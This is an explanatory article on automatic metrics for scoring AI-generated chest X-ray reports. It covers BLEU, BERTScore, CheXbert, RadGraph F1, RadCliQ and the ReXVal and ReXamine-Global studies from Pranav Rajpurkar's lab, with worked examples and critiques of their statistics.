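# How Pranav Rajpurkar's lab evaluates AI-generated radiology reports

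## Scoring reports by shared words, and the RadGraph alternative (to 2021)

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an imaging exam, and it is usually what the treating doctor reads and acts on. AI models can now write these reports directly from the image, most often a chest X-ray. They produce far more reports than radiologists could check by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to score the reports' accuracy automatically. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard Medical School who previously worked at Stanford University, leads a group that has built annotation schemes, automatic scores, test sets and a public leaderboard for this purpose, often with partners at Stanford.

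### Reports, models and references

The findings section of a chest X-ray report describes what the radiologist sees in the lungs, the heart, and the space around the lungs, along with any tubes or wires. The impression section gives the conclusion, often in a line or two. Other sections may cover the patient's history, the technique, or earlier scans used for comparison. A "finding" is a single observation about the image, including the absence of something, as in "no pneumothorax."

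A report-generation model takes one or more images and returns text for the findings, the impression or both. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, reviewed 14 studies of such models from 2020 to 2024. Most of the models pair an image encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, with a language decoder, which writes the report word by word. One of the models, CXR-RePaiR, instead retrieves the existing reports or sentences that best fit the image. A more recent review, *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, recommends evaluating these systems as drafting or decision-support tools because they do not reproduce everything a radiologist does.

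The models learn from pairs of images and radiologists' reports, most of which come from two American collections. MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 224,316 images.

These archives also make automatic scoring possible. Each image already has a radiologist's report, so a program can use that as the reference report and compare it with the candidate report, the one under test. This costs almost nothing, whereas having radiologists read the reports is slow and expensive. Only four of the 14 models that Tran and colleagues reviewed had any human evaluation, typically by two to four radiologists. But a reference report is one radiologist's account of an image, so if a candidate correctly mentions something that the radiologist left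 out, the comparison counts it as a mistake.

### Counting shared words

The first scores came from machine translation, where the problem looks similar: a program has produced a text and a human has produced a trusted one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed counting the words and runs of words that the two have in common. BLEU-2 is the version that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Let $p_1$ be the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and $p_2$ the share of its word pairs. A word in the reference can be matched only once, so repeating it gains nothing. Then

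$$\text{BLEU-2} = B \cdot \sqrt{p_1 \, p_2}$$

where $B$ is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference report reads "small left pleural effusion without pneumothorax". A pleural effusion is fluid in the space around a lung. A pneumothorax is air in that space, which can collapse the lung and can be an emergency. Candidate A reads "small left pleural effusion with pneumothorax", which differs from the reference by one word but reports a pneumothorax that isn't there. Candidate B reads "no pneumothorax and a tiny effusion on the left", which is correct.

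| | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (wrong) | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | $\sqrt{5/6 \times 3/5} \approx 0.71$ |
| Candidate B (right) | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

A shares the pairs "small left", "left pleural" and "pleural effusion" with the reference, and lacks only the two pairs containing "without". B shares the words "pneumothorax", "effusion" and "left", but none of its word pairs appear in the reference, so $p_2$ and the whole score are zero. Some implementations smooth the counts to avoid this. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of each $p_2$ raises B to 0.19 and A to 0.75, so A still wrongly scores higher. BLEU also normally pools its counts over a whole test set, which hides zeros like B's without making the counts any more sensitive to meaning.

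This problem is worse in radiology reports than in most kinds of writing. Much of a chest X-ray report consists of stock phrases about what is normal, and a model can get most of the available word matches by repeating them. Tran and colleagues likewise note that standard templates can raise word-overlap scores without improving diagnostic quality.

### Comparing meanings and labels

One response was to compare the meanings of words and drop the requirement of identical spelling. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, gave the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their score, BERTScore, uses BERT, a language model that represents each word as a vector depending on the words around it. Each word in the reference is paired with the most similar word in the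 candidate, and the average similarity gives a recall:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \, (\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the reference, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the vector for its $i$-th word, $\mathbf{c}_j$ is the vector for the candidate's $j$-th word, and their product measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The same calculation from the candidate's side gives the precision, $P$. Precision and recall combine into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. F1 is used throughout this field, ordinarily with precision as the share of the things a system reported that were correct and recall as the share of the correct things that it reported. F1 is high only when both are high.

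BERTScore should treat "tiny" and "small" as similar, which helps candidate B. It does much less to penalise candidate A, which still shares five of its six words with the reference. Replacing "without" with "with" will shift the vector for "pneumothorax" somewhat, but the formula gives no special weight to a word that reverses a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' optional weighting, which favours rare words, would probably make this problem worse, because "without" is common in radiology reports.

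Another approach checks whether the two reports agree on a fixed list of conditions. In *CheXbert* (2020), joint first authors Smit, Jain and Rajpurkar and their colleagues trained a BERT model to label reports in 14 categories: twelve abnormalities, support devices such as tubes, and "no finding". The model marks each of the first thirteen as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention the condition. They trained it first on labels from an older rule-based labeller and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports it reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rule-based labeller and 0.805 for one radiologist measured against another. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.940 for atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) down to 0.664 for lung lesions and 0.534 for a catch-all category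 of pleural abnormalities.

CheXbert similarity runs both reports through this labeller and compares the vectors it computes before assigning labels. This helps because an error-free labeller would correctly mark both the reference and candidate B as positive for effusion and negative for pneumothorax, and candidate A as positive for pneumothorax. But the 14 categories include neither size nor side, so "Large right pleural effusion without pneumothorax" would get the same labels as the reference. A hiatal hernia has no category. The labeller may also work less well on reports from other hospitals. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the developers of Janus-Pro-CXR found its performance uneven on their own hospital data and built a second labeller to use beside it.

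Researchers choose among such scores by comparing them with human judgement, often using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of candidates that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With only candidates A and B, there is one pair. A radiologist would put B first and BLEU-2 puts A first, so tau is −1. Zhang and colleagues used tau, among other measures, to show that BERTScore agreed with human judgements of translations better than BLEU did. But until 2021, nobody in this line of work had a comparable set of radiologists' judgements on chest X-ray reports.

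### RadGraph: a report as a graph

RadGraph keeps the detail that a list of 14 labels discards. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme for marking up nearly every statement about the image in a report. Radiologists applied the scheme to several hundred reports, and the team trained a model to do the same automatically. They presented RadGraph as a resource for research on radiology text and images in general, and it was later used as the basis of a score, RadGraph F1.

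RadGraph was mainly a Stanford project. Eight of the twelve authors worked there, including the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, whose earlier reporting scheme RadGraph adapts. Three were at VinBrain, a Vietnamese company. Rajpurkar, who shared senior authorship with Langlotz, was the only author at Harvard.

The scheme has two parts. An entity is a word or a run of adjacent words, and it takes one of four types:

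- Anatomy: a body part or a word that narrows one down, such as "lung".
- Observation, definitely present: something the radiologist sees or diagnoses, such as "effusion", or a more general description such as "increased".
- Observation, uncertain.
- Observation, definitely absent.

Each of the three kinds of relation points from one entity to another. *Modify* links a descriptive word to what it describes, where both are anatomy or both are observations. *Located at* links an observation to a piece of anatomy. *Suggestive of* links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as when an opacity may indicate pneumonia.

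The table below applies the scheme to the reference sentence. The annotation was made for this report and is modelled on the dataset's worked example.

| Word | Entity type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| small | Observation, definitely present | modify → effusion |
| left | Anatomy | modify → pleural |
| pleural | Anatomy | none |
| effusion | Observation, definitely present | located at → pleural |
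| without | not an entity | none |
| pneumothorax | Observation, definitely absent | none |

The graph has no node for "without". The label on "pneumothorax" records its meaning instead, so the error in candidate A appears as one label changing from absent to present. The graph also records side and size, which CheXbert's labels do not. But its nodes are still the report's own words. Candidate B would produce a node for "tiny" where the reference has "small", and no node for "pleural", and the graph would not record that the two sentences mean the same thing.

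### The annotated reports and the model's accuracy

Three board-certified radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, annotated the reports. They practised on three pilot rounds of about 15 reports each, which the team used to revise the scheme and then discarded. For development, they annotated 500 MIMIC-CXR reports, one radiologist per report, marking 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. The team used 425 of these reports for training and 75 for tuning. For the test set, two radiologists independently annotated each of another 100 reports, 50 from MIMIC-CXR and 50 from CheXpert, which makes it possible to compare the model with the radiologists and the radiologists with each other.

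In the development reports, the annotations covered at least part of 87.7% of the sentences in the findings and impression sections, and 46.4% of the words. The lower word coverage is less of a concern because the remaining words include ones like "the" and "is".

Jain and colleagues tried several architectures, and the best one finds entities and relations jointly. They counted a relation as correct only if the model identified the exact boundaries and types of both entities and the right type of directed relation between them. The F1 figures below pool all types. Kappa measures agreement between two annotators beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

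| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Entities: model F1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Entities: F1 between radiologists | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Relations: model F1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Relations: F1 between radiologists | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Entities: kappa between radiologists | 0.974 | 0.829 |
| Relations: kappa between radiologists | 0.841 | 0.397 |

On CheXpert, the model comes within 0.02 of the radiologists on relations, but mostly because the radiologists agree so little with each other. MIMIC-CXR is the more informative comparison, and there the model is well behind. The model did worst on uncertain observations, with an F1 of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR against 0.95 between radiologists. This weakness matters because radiologists hedge often. The estimate is rough, since the 50 MIMIC-CXR test reports contain only 43 uncertain observations. The sample is also skewed, with 90% of the test reports concerning women,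 compared with 45% of the training reports.

Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the radiologists disagreed so much more on CheXpert than on MIMIC-CXR, but they tested neither. The two collections may contain different shares of intensive-care patients, whose reports read differently. CheXpert reports also concentrate their content in fewer sentences. Annotators marked something in 70.7% of CheXpert sentences, compared with 92.3% of sentences in the MIMIC-CXR test reports, yet they marked a slightly larger share of the words in CheXpert. Dense sentences have modifiers that apply to other modifiers, and there is often more than one reasonable way to draw the arrows between them.

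The individual disagreements fit the second explanation fairly well. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist marked "bands", "coarse" and "linear" as each modifying "opacity", while the other marked each word as modifying the next. In "pleural tube", one read "pleural" as the location and the other read it as the type of tube. They also disagreed about whether "cephalad portion" was one entity or two, and whether a tube tip "not clearly seen" was present or uncertain. The scheme has no single correct answer for "right greater than left pleural effusions".

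Few of these differences would matter to a patient. Two radiologists who draw different arrows between the words of "coarse linear opacity" still understand the phrase the same way. So a kappa of 0.397 is much stronger evidence that counts of exact arrows are unreliable than that radiologists misunderstand each other's reports. Any score based on those counts is affected by this unreliability as well as by the model's own mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 study of a current report-writing model, still cites the extractor's accuracy of 0.73 to 0.82 as a reason to read RadGraph-based scores with caution.

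The team then used the model to annotate another 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports, labeling about 6.2 million entities and 4.4 million relations. They released the annotations and the model.

The scheme deliberately leaves out the history and comparison sections, on the grounds that other parts of the patient's record document that information better and that including it would have made annotation harder. It has one level of uncertainty between present and absent, which covers everything from "probably" to "cannot be excluded". It has no label for a finding's importance, so an invented pneumothorax and a misplaced "mild" each count as one wrong entity. The annotated reports are all chest X-ray reports from two American hospitals.

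### RadGraph2 and RadGraph-XL

The original scheme also has no way to mark change over time, although radiologists constantly compare an image with earlier ones. "Pleural effusion has increased" and "pleural effusion has diminished" call for different responses, but the 2021 scheme labels both "increased" and "diminished" as observations. *RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023), on which Rajpurkar was again a joint senior author, added eight entity types for change. One marks no change, four mark a condition that appears, worsens, improves or resolves, and three mark a device that appears, moves or disappears.

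Four radiologists and a hospital physician re-annotated the 600 original reports and added 200 new ones, for a total of 23,457 entities and 17,373 relations. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a median kappa of 0.996, but this is hard to compare with the 2021 figures because they started from existing labels and were told to leave most of them alone. A new model, trained to use the fact that "worsening" is a kind of "change", reached a relation F1 of 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.74 on CheXpert. Older architectures trained on the same data reached at most 0.86 and 0.72. The rarer labels remain almost untested. For example, the test reports contain only one example of a condition resolving. The scheme also cannot represent a change that the radiologist is unsure about.

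*RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2024), produced at Stanford and VinBrain without Rajpurkar, extended the original scheme to other scans and body parts. Its dataset contains 2,300 reports on chest CT, abdominal and pelvic CT, brain MR and chest X-rays, with about 406,000 entities and relations between them. Abdominal CT reports average 577 words, compared with 111 for reports in the original dataset. Two radiologists annotated each report and a third settled disagreements, which must have been common, since average agreement was between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of scan.

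The original RadGraph model performed poorly on the new material, with a relation F1, averaged over the three kinds of relation, of 0.453 on the RadGraph-XL test set. A model trained on the new data scored 0.691. On the original chest X-ray test set, the old model scored 0.692 and the new one 0.694. The extra annotation made the method usable on other kinds of scan and left its accuracy on chest X-rays almost unchanged.

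## Testing the scores against radiologists: RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ (2022–2023)

RadGraph F1 scores a candidate report by how much its RadGraph graph overlaps with the reference report's graph. Feiyang Yu, Mark Endo and colleagues in Rajpurkar's group proposed the score in an August 2022 preprint. They also compared it and three older scores with radiologists' judgements, and built a composite score called RadCliQ.

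### RadGraph F1

Two entities match if they have the same words and the same type. Two relations match if they have the same type and the entities at both ends match. The program computes one F1 for the entities and another for the relations, and takes the mean:

$$\text{RadGraph F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{entities}} + F1_{\text{relations}}}{2}$$

A model's overall result is the average over all its reports, as *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains.

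The table shows this calculation, done by hand, for the earlier example, in which candidate A falsely reports a pneumothorax and candidate B is correct but worded differently. The reference has five entities and three relations.

| | Matching entities | Entity F1 | Matching relations | Relation F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (wrong) | 4 of its 5 | 0.80 | 3 of its 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
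| Candidate B (right) | 3 of its 4 | 0.67 | 0 of its 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The dangerous report, A, still scores higher. "Pneumothorax" has no relation to anything else in the reference, so A loses one entity match and no relation matches for giving it the wrong label. In a report with 20 entities, the same mistake would lower the score even less.

B loses points for its wording. "Tiny" doesn't match "small", so the relation between size and effusion doesn't match either. B also locates the effusion at "left", while the reference locates it at "pleural". Changing "tiny" to "small" would raise B's score from 0.33 to 0.64 without changing the report's meaning, but the score would still be well below A's.

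Other groups have since calculated RadGraph F1 differently. One common variant, described in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025), matches entities together with their relations instead of averaging a separate score for each. *RADAR* (2025) lists MAIRA-1, a Microsoft model, at 0.243 on the average and 0.296 on the variant. Its successor, MAIRA-2, scores 0.346 and 0.396. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, suggest that the average may overstate agreement between complex reports, though it gives the lower figure for these two models.

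The documentation for their software package, also called RadEval, shows the same two pairs of short reports scoring 0.72, 0.61 and 0.61 overall under three variants of RadGraph F1. It lists the version used in RadCliQ separately. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the original extraction model with RadGraph-XL. RadGraph F1 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same variant and extraction model.

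### Six radiologists count errors

The study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in August 2023. In Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, Rajpurkar called accurate evaluation "the critical first step" toward AI reports that are clinically useful and trustworthy. A longer version of the announcement, *Scientists design new way to score accuracy of AI-generated radiology reports* (Pesheva, 2023), adds that he expects scores closer to radiologists' judgement to speed up the development of AI that fits into clinical work.

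The order matters because developers use scores to choose between models, and sometimes to train them. If a score doesn't penalize some kind of error, developers can end up with models that make that error. In an example from the RadEval documentation, the reference is "No pleural effusion" and the model writes "Pleural effusion". BERTScore is still 0.893 out of 1, so training a model to raise its BERTScore would push it toward this mistake. RadGraph's score falls from 1.0 to 0.50.

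To test the scores, the team needed radiologists to judge many pairs of reports. As Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, they picked 50 chest X-ray studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used the impression section of each as the reference. For each reference, they found the training report that scored highest on BLEU-2, and likewise on BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. This produced four candidates per study and 200 pairs in all. According to the preprint, they searched 185,538 studies.

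Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators of the study, then compared each candidate with its reference. They saw the reference first and the four candidates below it in random order, without knowing which score had selected which candidate. They counted errors in six categories:

1. a finding that is not in the reference
2. a finding missing from the candidate
3. a finding in the wrong location or position
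4. a finding with the wrong severity
5. a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
6. a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan.

Within each category, the radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, a distinction the team took from the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme. They compared the candidate reports with the reference reports, not with the X-rays, so their counts depend on the reference report just as the automatic scores do.

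### What retrieved reports can and cannot test

The candidates are all real reports about other patients. The Harvard announcement calls them AI-generated, but no AI model wrote them. Yu and colleagues give two reasons for using them. Radiologists can pick out individual errors when a candidate resembles the reference, whereas two unrelated reports are hard to compare. And because each candidate is the best available match under one score, its errors show which mistakes a report can contain and still do well on that score.

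In one example from the preprint, the reference describes low lung volumes on both sides, crowded vessel markings and atelectasis at both lung bases. The report with the highest BERTScore mentions the low volumes and the atelectasis. The report with the highest RadGraph F1 mentions the low volumes on both sides but leaves out the atelectasis.

The main drawback is that ReXVal contains mostly good reports and, according to the dataset's notes, may not represent generated reports that differ a lot from the reference. A human wrote each candidate to describe a real patient coherently, so mistakes peculiar to AI models, such as a report that contradicts itself, should be rare. The selection method probably also puts the four original scores at a disadvantage against newer ones. Each of the four was used to select 50 candidates with the highest possible score, including some that it overrated,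 whereas newer scores were not used to select any.

ReXVal also does not record why a radiologist considered an error significant, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, so anyone building a score from its error counts has the radiologists' judgments but not their reasons.

### How well the scores agreed with the radiologists

The team averaged the six radiologists' error counts for each candidate and compared the averages with each score using Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties. A higher number in the table means that candidates with better scores more consistently had fewer errors.

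| 2022 preprint, 200 pairs | Tau, all errors | Tau, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the score ranks 75% of pairs of candidates in the same order as the radiologists and 25% in the opposite order. Surprisingly, BERTScore came first although it is not specialized for medicine, and simple word matching did about as well as RadGraph F1.

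But the study was too small to rank the four. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.497 to 0.503 for BERTScore's tau on all errors, which is implausibly narrow for 50 studies. In *FineRadScore*, Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested a later score from Rajpurkar's lab on the same 200 pairs and got an interval about 20 times as wide, from 0.631 to 0.756.

The likely explanation is a statistical slip. The team calculated tau for each of 1,000 random resamples of the studies. The spread of those values shows how uncertain tau is, but the team seems to have reported the uncertainty of their average, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. An interval for that average would be about as narrow as the published one. Widening the published interval by the same factor gives BERTScore a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which easily includes the other three scores.

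The radiologists also often gave different counts for the same report, which the preprint lists as a main limitation. Averaging the six counts smooths out much of this disagreement, so the taus measure how well a score tracks the panel's average. Agreement with any one radiologist would probably be lower.

The breakdown by category is more informative than the overall ranking, and it shows the weakness in BLEU-2 that candidate A illustrates. Candidates chosen for their BLEU-2 score contained an average of 0.807 false findings each, compared with 0.477 for BERTScore and 0.427 for RadGraph F1. For clinically significant false findings alone, the averages were 0.607, 0.363 and 0.300.

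CheXbert similarity had a different weakness, location errors. Its candidates averaged 0.227 each, twice BLEU-2's 0.113, which makes sense because CheXbert's labels don't record the side of the body. The team found no statistically significant differences in the other four categories.

Their significance tests probably also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treated the 300 counts for each score as separate observations, although the counts came from six readings of the same 50 reports. The difference between BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1 is probably still real, since BLEU-2's candidates had nearly twice as many false findings and the reason is easy to see.

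### Scoring real models

The team also scored reports from five models, using randomly chosen training reports as a baseline. BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1 ranked all five models above the random reports. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, even though BERTScore had the highest tau on the retrieved reports. The team suggests that real models' reports are worse than the retrieved ones and vary more in wording, and that the scores may behave differently on them.

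If so, a high tau on ReXVal is weak evidence that a score works on the reports people want to evaluate. But the comparison assumes that every model was better than random, and no radiologist checked this.

All five models scored far below the best retrieved reports. The best model, M2 Trans, had a RadGraph F1 of 0.110, compared with 0.677 for the reports retrieved by that score. On BLEU-2, the scores were 0.087 and 0.566. The retrieval method had a large advantage because it used the reference report to search for a match, while the models had only the image. So 0.677 is the ceiling for a system that reuses MIMIC-CXR training reports, and it doesn't show how well a model could do from the image alone. The score of a second radiologist's report on the same X-ray would be a more useful benchmark.

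Later models have scored higher. *MAIRA-2* (2024) reports 0.346 for its model on MIMIC-CXR, and *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports an average of 0.251 for RadVLM on 3,000 studies. Both figures are for findings sections, which are usually longer than impressions, so comparing them with the 0.110 from 2022 doesn't directly measure progress.

### RadCliQ: predicting the number of errors

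RadCliQ, short for Radiology Report Clinical Quality, combines several scores into a prediction of how many errors radiologists would count. The 2022 version uses BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1, which the team chose because they had ranked all five models above random. They fitted a linear regression to the 200 ReXVal pairs:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

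Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's score is above the average. The regression predicts 1.642 errors for a candidate with average scores and 0.56 for one that is a standard deviation above average on both. It accounts for about 42% of the variation in the radiologists' error counts.

The formula predicts a negative number of errors for any candidate slightly more than 1.5 standard deviations above average on both scores. Huang and colleagues, using a later version, report averages as low as −1.249 for reports they had corrected to match the reference. RadCliQ is therefore safer for comparing reports or models than for counting errors.

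RadCliQ also inherits the faults of the metrics it combines. Candidate A scores higher than candidate B on both BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1, and a higher score on either lowers the predicted number of errors. The 2022 formula must therefore rate candidate A as the better report, despite its invented pneumothorax. No choice of weights could fix this as long as both scores count in a report's favour. RadCliQ is also fitted to the total number of errors, so significant and insignificant errors count equally.

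The 2022 RadCliQ had a tau of 0.522, slightly above BERTScore's 0.500. The team calculated this on the same 200 pairs they had used to fit the formula, which normally makes a score look better than it is. The effect should be small here, because the regression has only three fitted numbers. A bigger problem is that the lead over BERTScore is much smaller than the real uncertainty. Report length may also explain some of the agreement, since Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found in *RadRef* that length alone has a tau of 0.546 with ReXVal's pooled error counts.

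By the formula's estimate, reports from M2 Trans had only 5.5% fewer errors than randomly chosen reports, and those from the next best model, the lab's own CXR-RePaiR, had 2.6% fewer.

### The 2023 version

The published article changed both the formula and the test. RadCliQ now combines all four scores, and the team tested it on 40 pairs that they had kept out of the fitting. Huang and colleagues quote the article's results:

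| 2023 article, 40 held-out pairs | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ | 0.615 | 0.450 to 0.749 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.537 | 0.330 to 0.717 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.528 | 0.357 to 0.687 |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.273 to 0.671 |
| BLEU | 0.414 | 0.156 to 0.635 |

These intervals are believable and all overlap. RadCliQ has the best estimate, but with only 40 pairs, its lead over the individual scores could be luck. CheXbert similarity moved from last to first among the four individual scores, which shows how unstable the ranking is. Tran and colleagues describe RadGraph F1 as the individual score that agrees best with radiologists, but neither set of figures supports that.

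RadCliQ's tau rose from 0.522 to 0.615, but the two tests used different sets of pairs, so the rise doesn't measure how much the new formula helped. *ReFINE* (2024) reports a tau of 0.631 for the new version on ReXVal, but the team fitted that version to ReXVal data.

The lab calls the new version RadCliQ-v1. The lab's public code, *CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), switched to v1 on 15 May 2023, and its leaderboard, *ReXrank* (2024), also uses v1. The older RadCliQ-v0 is still common in papers that compare models, according to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, partly because researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones. *MAIRA-1* (2023) gives this reason for using v0.

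Even the definition of v0 is uncertain. *MAIRA-1* describes it as a regression on BLEU and RadGraph F1, which matches the preprint. *ReXamine-Global* (2024), from Rajpurkar's own lab, tests v0 and v1 separately but describes both as using scores such as BERTScore and CheXbert similarity. Some papers also change RadCliQ's components. For example, *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* computes RadCliQ with RadGraph-XL, although Yu and colleagues fitted the formula to the output of the original RadGraph model. A RadCliQ value therefore means little unless the paper gives the version and the extraction model.

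*GREEN* (2024), which introduced a competing score, objects that RadCliQ's weights are unknown and that a single number is not enough for clinical use. The first objection overlooks the RadCliQ preprint, which published the weights of the 2022 formula. The second is stronger, because a hospital that gets a poor RadCliQ score can't tell whether the model is inventing diseases or placing them on the wrong side of the body.

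RadCliQ has also done much worse on new data. Xu and colleagues had board-certified radiologists annotate another 624 candidate reports, using error categories that extend ReXVal's. RadCliQ's tau with the number of significant errors was only 0.107 in the right direction (interval 0.052 to 0.160), and RadGraph F1's was 0.011, indistinguishable from zero. Some of the drop may be because the new data pools findings sections with impressions, while ReXVal contains only impressions.

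## New hospitals and a public ranking of models: ReXamine-Global and ReXrank (2024–2025)

Every report in ReXVal came from one Boston hospital, and radiologists elsewhere write differently. *ReXamine-Global*, a 2024 study from Rajpurkar's lab, tested whether automatic scores still work on reports from other countries.

### The same errors in two styles

The team took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States, with a focus on emergency departments and intensive care. The Taiwanese reports are full of abbreviations such as "r/o" for "rule out". The German ones are machine translations with odd words like "ateal". For each of the 240 reports:

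1. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrote the report in the style of MIMIC-CXR while keeping its content. This gave a standardised reference.
2. GPT-4 then changed a few lines of the standardised reference, for example by reversing whether a condition was present. This gave the candidate.
3. Each metric scored the candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the standardised reference.
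4. A doctor counted the candidate's errors.

The two references should have the same content, so the candidate has the same errors compared with either one. A metric that measures content should therefore give it about the same score both times.

The table shows the published results averaged over the six hospitals. The last two columns give the lowest and highest Spearman correlation between the metric and the doctors' error counts at any one hospital. Spearman correlation, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means the metric and the doctors tended to agree.

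| Metric | Average score, original | Average score, standardised | Correlation, original | Correlation, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.86 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| RadCliQ-v0 (lower is better) | 2.39 | 0.86 | −0.22 to 0.21 | −0.12 to 0.35 |
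| RadCliQ-v1 (lower is better) | 0.52 | −0.61 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| FineRadScore (lower is better) | 4.29 | 4.05 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

The candidates scored significantly better against the standardised references on each of the first six metrics at every hospital. Only FineRadScore, which uses GPT-4 to list the lines that need correcting, showed no significant difference at any hospital.

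The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of style. GPT-4 had instructions to leave most lines of the standardised reference unchanged, so the candidate is largely a word-for-word copy. No real model matches a radiologist's report that closely, even on data from the hospital that supplied its training data. Still, a model tested on unfamiliar hospitals will score lower on these six metrics because of wording alone, and its developers could mistake this for a failure to read the images.

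The older metrics look worse on the correlations. With only 40 reports per hospital, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3, so a value of −0.06 can't be distinguished from zero. But BLEU-2's correlation with the doctors' assessments was negative at all six hospitals, so candidates with more errors tended to get higher BLEU-2 scores. Report length may explain this. A long report gives GPT-4 more lines to alter and has more words that can match. When the original is a single sentence, GPT-4 pads it with normal findings, so the match is poor even if there is only one error.

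FineRadScore clearly did best, but the test suited it because GPT-4 inserted the errors by altering lines, and FineRadScore uses GPT-4 to count the lines with errors. The same lab developed FineRadScore. Rewriting the references improved its agreement with the doctors at five hospitals but reduced it at the Saudi one, from 0.60 to 0.52, although the study's text describes a rise at all six. The doctors were an internal medicine physician and a radiology resident, and only one of them read most of the reports.

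In one of the study's failure examples, from Australia, the candidate report places a catheter and a chest drain on the wrong side and describes a pneumothorax that doesn't exist. The doctor counted six errors, but the report's BLEU-2 score was 0.42, well above that hospital's average of 0.23, because each error changed only a word or two.

In a case from Lebanon, RadGraph F1 was only 0.35 although the doctor counted just one error. The study attributes the low score to wording, such as "within the acceptable range" in place of "normal". But that error was a false report of consolidation and pneumonic infiltrates, which are signs of pneumonia. A count of one makes the candidate report look nearly perfect, so the doctors' counts also need some measure of severity.

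### Metrics that use a language model

FineRadScore does account for the severity of errors. It builds on ReFiSco, an earlier dataset from the lab in which radiologists corrected reports line by line and rated how serious each error was. FineRadScore uses a language model to find the smallest set of line corrections that would turn the candidate report into the reference report, and to rate the severity of each error from 1 to 4.

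There are several ways to reduce that list to one number. *ReXamine-Global* counted the lines that needed correcting and ignored severity. *ReXrank*, the paper that introduced the lab's leaderboard, used the severity of the worst line, as judged by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. A report with one error rated 4 therefore scores the same as a report with five such errors. The two versions of the score have the same name, but their values are not comparable.

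GREEN, developed at Stanford, also came out in 2024. Its language model lists the findings on which the two reports agree, then the candidate's errors in the six ReXVal categories, separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

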